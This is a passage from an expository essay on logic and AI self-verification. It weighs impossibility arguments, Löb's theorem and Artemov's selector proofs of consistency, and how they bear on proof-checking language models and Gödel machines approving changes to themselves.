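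Both impossibility papers assume that an AI system's reasoning amounts to a definite theory. Majumdar treats it as a theory from the start, and Gumbau Mezquita holds that a system able to express all computable functions contains PA. But a programming language can express all these functions without having any theorems. If a language model writes proofs and Lean's kernel checks them, the definite theory is Lean's, and Löb's theorem limits what that theory can prove about itself.

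### Has the barrier gone?

Artemov draws the opposite conclusion from his selector proofs of consistency. He claims they remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, leaving only problems of engineering, alignment and formal verification. He also uses them against J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human minds have an advantage over machines because no consistent machine can establish its own consistency.

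An AI that reasoned entirely in PA could use Artemov's construction to attach to each finished derivation a proof that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. For a system with axioms about the world, this would not guarantee true conclusions, as the agent with the wrong closing time shows. The construction also does not prove □P → P in general, a principle Artemov calls unprovable. A Gödel machine considering a faster proof searcher needs this principle for proofs it has not yet found, so selector proofs would not help it approve the change. Rice's theorem still applies, and selector proofs do not apply to a language model's marks, which are not derivations in PA.
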